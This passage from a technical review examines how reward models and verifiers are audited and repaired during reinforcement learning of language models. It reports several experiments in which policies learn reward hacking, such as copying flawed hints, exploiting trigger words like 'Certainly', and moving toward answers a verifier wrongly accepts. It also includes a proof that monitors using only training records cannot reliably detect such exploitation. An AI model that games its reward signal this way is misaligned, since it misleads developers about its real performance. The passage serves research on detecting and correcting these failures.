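limited to the range from −1 to 1. With an old margin of 0.02, a rubric that widens it to 0.04 earns 0.8, and a rubric that reverses it to −0.04 earns −0.8. If the old rubric preferred the worse answer, RACE therefore penalises the correction. It can make rankings clearer but has no outside judgement with which to correct them.

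Targeted training data still seems to help. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stored groups with uniformly sampled data, the policy's average score fell from 73.0 to 71.4, and the rubrics' score on RewardBench 2 fell from 49.2 to 47.9. This is one of the few comparisons between targeted and random data for repairing a scorer, though differences this small could partly reflect variation between runs.

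Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use GPT-4 as an outside judge to improve the reward model. Their method, UGDA, trains several versions of the reward model that share a base model but have different small add-on weights. The policy trains on the average of their rewards. UGDA collects all the answers the policy writes during training and keeps the half whose rewards vary most across the versions. Of those, it keeps the half whose gradients best match the gradients on a validation set. GPT-4 rates this remaining quarter from 1 to 5, the reward models learn to predict the ratings, and the policy trains again. Sun and colleagues report that UGDA produced better policies than competing methods.

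UGDA selects uncertain answers rather than low-scoring ones, and its measure of uncertainty, the variance of an answer's scores across versions of the reward model, has two weaknesses. If every version makes the same mistake, the variance is low and UGDA may overlook the answer. The variance can also be high even when the versions agree about quality. If one version gives two answers 1.0 and 0.0 and another gives them 5.0 and 4.0, each answer has a variance of 4, although the versions agree on the ranking and the margin and differ only by the undetermined constant for each prompt. Using the variance of the margins would avoid the second problem, but not the first.

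### Testing repairs before adopting them

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method to the full cycle. The method trains policies for creative writing and role-play, starting with a single rubric. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores from each part of the scoring system. If it finds a problem, it proposes several repairs, which can change the criteria, add a checklist or a penalty for a specific flaw, or combine the scores differently.

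The old system and each proposed repair then score the same recent answers. By default, these come from 12 prompts: three whose answers scored low, three whose answers scored high, three whose scores varied widely and three chosen at random. A repair must run without errors, must not noticeably worsen any of several measures of reliability, and must still distinguish between the answers. The old system stays unless the evidence supports a repair as an improvement.

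At step 25 of one writing run, GPT-5.4 flagged that the scores barely differed between answers and that many answers followed a template. The chosen repair tightened three criteria to penalise placeholder text and vague claims presented as specific ones. On 48 recent answers, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed rubric | EvoRS |
|---|---|---|---|
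| Writing quality | 54.9 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Reward hacking in writing | 7.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| Role-play quality | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| Reward hacking in role-play | 6.1% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

Reward hacking here means patterns, defined in advance, that earn a high reward without the intended quality. With the fixed rubric, these patterns became more common in both tasks, and role-play got slightly worse than before training. EvoRS avoided both problems, but its advantage in writing quality was less than a point.

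Li and colleagues also trained a policy from the start with EvoRS's final scoring system. Role-play quality was 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the system changed during training. One possible reason is that the late repairs addressed mistakes that the early policy didn't make. A scoring system that works well at the end of a run may therefore work poorly at the start. Role-play quality also fell, to 63.9, when EvoRS no longer had the option of rejecting all the proposed repairs.

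The test before a repair is adopted is small. If the repair introduces an error that affects 5% of prompts, there is a 54% chance that 12 random prompts will include none of those affected. The checks also rely on how the scores behave and on a model's reviews, so a repair could pass even if it moves the scores away from what people prefer.

In the writing runs, the average training step took 802 seconds with EvoRS and 511 with the fixed rubric. GPT-5.4's reviews took only about 49 of the additional 291 seconds. The more elaborate scoring probably took much of the rest.

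### Updating the scorer at every step

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, have no separate repair phase. They train agents that act over many steps, and update the policy and the reward model together. For each action, the reward model votes three times on whether it helped, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The action's reward is

R = outcome + average vote

where the outcome is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each vote then earns R multiplied by the vote, so votes that match the sign of R become more likely.

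Suppose the verifier marks an attempt as failed and the votes on one action are +1, +1 and −1. Then R = −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, and training favours the negative vote even though it was outvoted. Even a unanimous vote against the outcome can only cancel it. If the outcome is a false negative, training teaches the reward model to repeat the verifier's mistake and reject good actions.

The method also uses a summary of the reward model's criticisms to rewrite tasks that the policy solves less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. It accepts an easier version only if the policy's success rate rises but stays below 80%. Rewriting tasks gives the policy something to learn from, but it can also remove evidence that a task was faulty. A developer should audit tasks that always fail before the system replaces them.

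The table gives success rates on task types outside the training data, for a text-based game and for computer use.

| What training updates | ALFWorld (game) | OSWorld (computer use) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.9% | 16.1% |
| Policy | 59.3% | 19.8% |
| Policy and reward model | 61.8% | 20.0% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 63.6% | 21.3% |

Most of the gain came from training the policy with a fixed reward model. The later gains are small for test sets of 134 and 139 tasks. In a programming experiment where the reward model writes tests for the policy's code, updating the reward model raised the share of correct tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%. As in earlier experiments, the policy improved much less, with its accuracy rising only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

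### Comparing rewards after a repair

When the scorer changes, the reward curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. Suppose the old scorer gives the policy's answers an average of 0.70, and a stricter, repaired version gives the same answers 0.62. After 100 more training steps, the policy's new answers average 0.66 under the repaired scorer. The curve has fallen from 0.70 to 0.66, even though the policy's average under the repaired scorer has risen by 0.04. Scoring the same saved answers with both versions at every change shows how much of the difference comes from the scorer and how much from the policy.

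Such a shift distorts the reward curve more than it harms training. In GRPO, a change that is equal for all answers to a prompt cancels out. PPO's value function has to learn the new reward level, so Ackermann and colleagues reset it.

The methods differ in how they keep results comparable and guard against new errors:

| Method | When the scorer changes | What stays comparable | Guard against new errors |
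|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | Every 100,000 samples | The larger reward model that judges the answers | The KL penalty keeps the policy near the answers that the weights favour |
| UGDA | Between two rounds of policy training | The range of rewards, because GPT-4's ratings are mapped onto it | Ratings from GPT-4 |
| RACE | When high scores stop differing | The frozen judge, though its rubrics change | A penalty for reversing the old ranking |
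| EvoRS | At most every five steps | Scores from both versions on the same answers | The option of keeping the old version |
| RLAnything | Every step | The outcome of each attempt, but not the difficulty of rewritten tasks | Training towards the outcome |

Each guard can catch only the errors that its own standard reveals. RACE protects the old rubric's mistakes along with its correct rankings, and RLAnything relies on the outcome being right. The off-policy correction gives less weight to answers that the policy has stopped writing, so the reward model may get worse at scoring them. EvoRS tests repairs only on recent answers, so a new repair could undo an older one and still pass. Testing repairs on saved answers from earlier rounds, with independent judgements, would help catch this.

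## When low-scoring samples mislead

A search of the lowest scores can't find bad answers that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning makes these answers more common because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores high. As the policy gets better at exploiting the reward model's errors, there are also fewer low-scoring answers left to examine.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a policy on a small task where this happened almost completely. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has a mistake in the other ten, so a policy that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and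 rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

| Share of test answers | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

In this task the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so an auditor who read every rejected answer would have found no scoring errors, before or after training. The verifier rejected only 0.6% of answers after training.

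The error was easy to exploit because, before GRPO began, the policy gave accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The experiment therefore shows how badly an audit of low scores can mislead, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that examining the rest of the training data as well is not, in general, enough for an auditor to find the problem. They assume a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer. They also assume that the auditor has a record of all prompts, answers and rewards, and of the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step, but no judgement of correctness except the verifier's.

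Suppose two training runs have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices, but every answer the verifier accepts is correct in the first run, while some are wrong in the second. The policy writes the same first answer in both runs, gets the same reward and makes the same update, so its second answer is also the same, and so on. The two training records are therefore identical. Any alarm based on the record will go off in both runs, which is a false alarm in the first, or in neither, which misses the errors in the second. Training for longer or logging more quantities doesn't help.

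Knowing that the verifier makes errors isn't enough to identify them. Suppose it accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a prompt, and only one is correct. The record is the same whichever answer is correct, so a rule that picks 12 is right in one case and wrong in the other. Guessing at random does no better, since the probabilities of error in the two cases also add up to 1.

The same swap defeats any method that adjusts training using only the record. If an update makes the wrong answers rarer but not the correct ones, then after the swap the same update makes the correct answers rarer but not the wrong ones. This applies to the KL penalty too, which limits how much the probability of an accepted wrong answer can change but doesn't determine whether it goes up or down. If the policy's divergence from the reference model is K, that probability can differ from the reference model's by at most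 √(K/2), or 10 percentage points for K = 0.02.

The result rules out only a guarantee of detecting reward hacking that holds whichever accepted answers are correct. Detection may still work well if the monitor uses knowledge of the task from outside the record. For example, anyone who can add would reject 12 as the answer to 7 + 8. A monitor that tracks only rewards, gradients or the policy's probabilities can't offer the same assurance, however sophisticated its statistics are.

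Real verifiers also reject correct answers. Allowing for this adds possible cases without removing the ones in the proof, so the limit still holds. The argument also extends to low scores, because two cases could differ only in which rejected answers are good. Reward rankings, including those within a group, use only the record, so they can't establish that a low score is a mistake. Margins and SEAM scores can do better because they use a label or a reference answer.

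### When accepted errors take over

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers doesn't always make the policy worse. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 35%, this share falls from 48% to 45.5%. If q rises only to 25%, it increases to 52.5%, even though a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

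In simulations with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues started with p at about 67% and varied q. With q at 10%, the policy became more correct as its reward rose. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the run.

Whether q grows also depends on what the policy has to change to raise its reward. Let s be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make a group of answers more likely, with subscripts for correct answers (G), accepted wrong answers (H) and rejected answers (N). Then q grows exactly when

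(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. For example, correct answers might be longer than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers longer still. As the policy learns to write longer answers, its answers become longer than the correct ones. The second term is never negative and, with the directions fixed, grows with q, so accepted wrong answers can reinforce themselves.

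Rejected answers therefore influence training even if the verifier scored every one of them correctly. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues kept the starting values of p and q the same and changed only the features of the rejected answers. This change alone determined whether correctness eventually fell.

### Correcting training with audits

Since the record alone isn't enough, Moya and colleagues add audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. They use the wrong answers to estimate h, the direction that would make accepted errors more likely, and push the policy the other way. This can also suppress correct answers, which may share a format with the wrong ones. They therefore first remove the part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises the reward fastest:

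v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

Subtracting a small multiple of v does not change how fast acceptance grows, at least for very small steps. So if the correction makes accepted errors less likely, it must make correct answers more likely by the same amount. The correction must also be strong enough to overcome the verifier's push towards the errors.

Developers can audit a random sample of the accepted answers instead of all of them. If they check a quarter, they count each error four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier. The table shows the results on the digit task, with and without removing the part along g.

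| Method | Accepted answers audited | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% |
| Audits, with v | All | 97.2% |
| Audits, with v | A quarter | 95.2% |
| Audits, with h | All | 98.4% |
| Audits, with h | A quarter | 96.1% |

The policy improved faster with v, with 85.0% of its answers correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% for h when every accepted answer was audited, but the final result was no better. Most of the benefit came from having any outside judgement at all, and with v, an average of 72 judgements per run was enough. A real task would probably need more, because here the audits were always right and nearly all the errors had one simple cause.

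### Whether errors at the low end matter

Audits of low scores can find false negatives, but correcting them isn't always worthwhile. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the policy's true reward increases. In the simplest version of their theory, there is one prompt and the answers have no features in common. Training then changes the logit of an answer y, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

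π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. This gives five kinds of error:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best answer | Harmful: the policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a reward above the average but below the best, and starts out likelier than the best answer | Harmful: the policy may stall on the bad answer |
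| An answer gets a wrong reward that is below the average | Usually benign, unless the answer is one of the best |
| An answer that the policy hardly ever gives gets a wrong reward | Benign |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Can be beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on it |

The third kind covers many of the errors that a search of low scores would find. Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.5, and an answer that deserves 0.3 gets 0. Training makes the answer less likely with either reward, so correcting the error changes little. The average reward never falls during exact training, so an answer whose reward starts below the average stays below it. This is less certain when answers are related, because rewarding one answer can raise the probability of a similar one.

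The theory is compatible with the evidence from TinyV that repairing false negatives helps. Under the theory, the third kind of error is benign only if the answer isn't one of the best. When the true reward is also pass or fail, every correct answer is one of the best, so no false negative is benign for this reason. A false negative is still benign under the theory if the policy hardly ever gives the rejected answer.

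If the policy does give the answer fairly often, the harm depends on whether the verifier accepts other good answers to the prompt. Take a policy that gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and wrong answer C the other 50%. The formula above gives the initial speed at which the share of correct answers rises:

| Answers that the verifier accepts | Initial rise in the share of correct answers, per unit of training time |
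|---|---|
| A and B | 0.095 |
| A only | 0.032 |
| None | 0 |

If the verifier rejects B, the policy initially learns a third as fast. With enough training, it would still learn to answer correctly, but always with A. If the verifier rejects both A and B, the policy learns nothing from this prompt, however long it trains.

So the two findings are compatible, since real runs have a limited budget and slower learning can leave the policy less accurate at the end. A verifier can also wrongly reject good answers across whole groups of prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that training leveled off when false negatives spanned an entire domain. Sometimes a policy gets around this, as when one answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English. An auditor should therefore prioritize prompts for which the scorer rejects every good answer over those for which it rejects one of several.

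Partly correct answers are a separate problem, because raising their scores can do harm. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each requirement met with one that gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Partial credit worked better in other cases, particularly when the policy almost never met both requirements. So when an auditor finds a mediocre answer with a low score, a fairer score won't necessarily improve training.

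### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect of verifier errors depends more on whether the policy can exploit them than on how common they are. For random errors, the error rates are still useful. If ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, random errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

The factor is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the group average. In the earlier example, the policy answers correctly 40% of the time and the verifier has ρ⁻ = 0.25 and ρ⁺ = 0.10, so J = 0.65. The average reward is 0.36. A correct answer has an expected reward of 0.75, which is 0.39 above the average, and a wrong answer has an expected reward of 0.10, which is 0.26 below it. With an accurate verifier, these differences would be 0.60 and 0.40, so the verifier's errors shrink both to 65% of their correct size.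 Also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the factor only slightly here, to 0.66.

Now suppose the false positives have a pattern. The verifier accepts every wrong answer that begins with "Certainly" and rejects all other wrong answers. Such answers make up 6% of the total, so both error rates are unchanged. The false negatives are still random. The table gives the expected reward minus the average.

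| Answer | Share of answers | Accurate verifier | Random errors | False positives with a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | +0.60 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, begins with "Certainly" | 6% | −0.40 | −0.26 | +0.64 |
| Wrong, begins differently | 54% | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.36 |

J is 0.65 in both of the last two columns. Random errors make the policy learn the right behaviour more slowly, whereas the patterned errors give the highest reward to wrong answers that begin with "Certainly". If the policy starts giving such answers more often, ρ⁺ rises and the original value of J no longer applies.

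Counting the errors among rejected answers can't show whether the verifier's errors have a pattern. In both cases, the verifier rejects 640 of 1,000 answers, including 100 correct ones, and accepts 60 wrong ones. But when the errors have a pattern, all 60 wrong answers it accepts begin with the same word, which an auditor of the accepted answers would probably notice.

The experiments in the survey mostly fit this account. Lv and colleagues (2025) found that reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions reduced the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still positive at 0.4. The type of random error also matters. Rad and colleagues (2026) trained policies on programming tasks and got a score of 20.8 without errors. With J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most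 were false positives.

False positives that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the verifier instead rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trigger word raised the reward and how often the policy used it at the start of training. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that was rewarded only half the time.

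Some false positives that follow a pattern seem to do little harm. Zhang's weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. An auditor who finds a pattern among accepted answers should check whether it is becoming more common before concluding that it has ruined the run.

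### How selection creates false improvements

Even when low-scoring samples are informative, selecting the lowest scores exaggerates how bad the samples are. A prompt's average score over a few rollouts depends partly on chance, so prompts score lowest partly because they are hard and partly because the policy happened to write answers that scored lower than usual.

Suppose the score is the sum of a true signal and independent noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The lowest 20% of a normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest 20% of scores average 1.40 × √2 ≈ 1.98 below the mean. Because the signal accounts for half the variance, it accounts for half of this shortfall, and the true signal for the selected prompts averages only 0.99 below the mean.

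If a developer samples new answers and scores them, the noise is different but the signal is the same. The average of the selected prompts rises from −1.98 to −0.99, although nobody has repaired anything. The size of this false improvement depends on how noisy the scores are:

| Share of the variance that is signal | Measured shortfall of the lowest 20% | True shortfall | Improvement without any repair |
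|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.48 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 3.13 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

Noise also makes the list of low-scoring prompts less reliable. When half the variance in scores is noise, only about 57% of the prompts selected as the lowest 20% truly belong there. A second list made from new rollouts would share about 44% of its prompts with the first. Before making any repairs, a developer can compare two such lists to see how much of the ranking is noise.

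To measure the effect of a repair, the developer needs a control group without it. Suppose the score on the selected prompts rises from −1.98 to −0.69 after the repair, a gain of 1.29. If the unrepaired policy scores −0.99 on new answers to the same prompts, the repair contributed only 0.30 of that gain. Comparing repaired prompts with unrepaired ones under the same new policy is less reliable, because training on some prompts can also improve the policy's answers to others. If the scorer has changed, the same judge should score both sets of answers.

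Selection also matters when a frozen reward model scores single answers, because the model tends to underrate the answers it scores lowest and overrate those it scores highest. In the example above, the top 20% would score an average of 1.98 above the mean, but their true quality would average only 0.99 above it. The bottom 20% would be underrated by the same amount, but training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers.

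### Conditions for trusting a diagnosis

The table lists six conditions for a reliable diagnosis and a way to check each of them.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement independent of the scorer | The audit repeats the scorer's mistakes | Give the judge answers of known quality, including some that the scorer gets wrong, and count the judge's errors |
| On-policy samples | The audit finds errors that no longer affect training | Sample new answers from the current checkpoint and compare the error rates with those of the last audit |
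| Comparison within prompts | The ranking reflects the constant for each prompt | Add a different random number to all scores for each prompt and confirm that the list stays the same |
| A random-selection control | The new data may help because there is more of it, whichever prompts it comes from | Make the same amount of data from random prompts and train with the same number of steps |
| Fresh test data | A chance improvement looks like a repair | Test the old and new versions on prompts that played no part in the selection or repair |
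| A matching audit of high scores | False positives stay hidden | Have the same judge assess equally many high-scoring answers without seeing any scores |

Adding judges doesn't ensure independent judgments, because different language models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Answers of known quality are a better test, especially if they contain the kinds of errors the auditor is looking for.

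The audit's on-policy samples need to be recent and to cover the full range of problem difficulty that the policy meets in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that judged answers without a reference. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Sampling mainly from easy problems can be efficient when error rates are similar across prompts, but here it would have missed most of the verifier's false negatives.

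The sample should also cover many prompts rather than many rollouts for a few. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on rollouts for the same prompt. At that correlation, eight rollouts for one prompt provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, since 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7. Some of the correlation may come from prompt difficulty, but the auditor loses the same amount of information either way.

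A small audit of high scores is enough to detect a common problem. By the earlier 3/n rule, about 30 random accepted answers are enough to find an error that affects 10% of them, and about 300 are enough for one that affects 1%. Rarer errors can still matter if the policy later learns to exploit them.

Developers can look for such errors before training by writing bad answers and checking whether the verifier accepts them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this for mathematics, programming and tool calls, which are structured instructions that a language model sends to other software. Verifiers with planted bugs accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong mathematics answer that earned a reward. Stricter verifiers accepted none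 of the wrong answers, but Ray had designed them to catch the same kinds of errors, so this doesn't show that they would reject new kinds that a policy discovers.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, which some tasks would allow. A tool-call checker accepted none of 80 bad calls, but it failed to parse any of them. Developers who report that a verifier accepted no bad answers should therefore also report how many it could parse.
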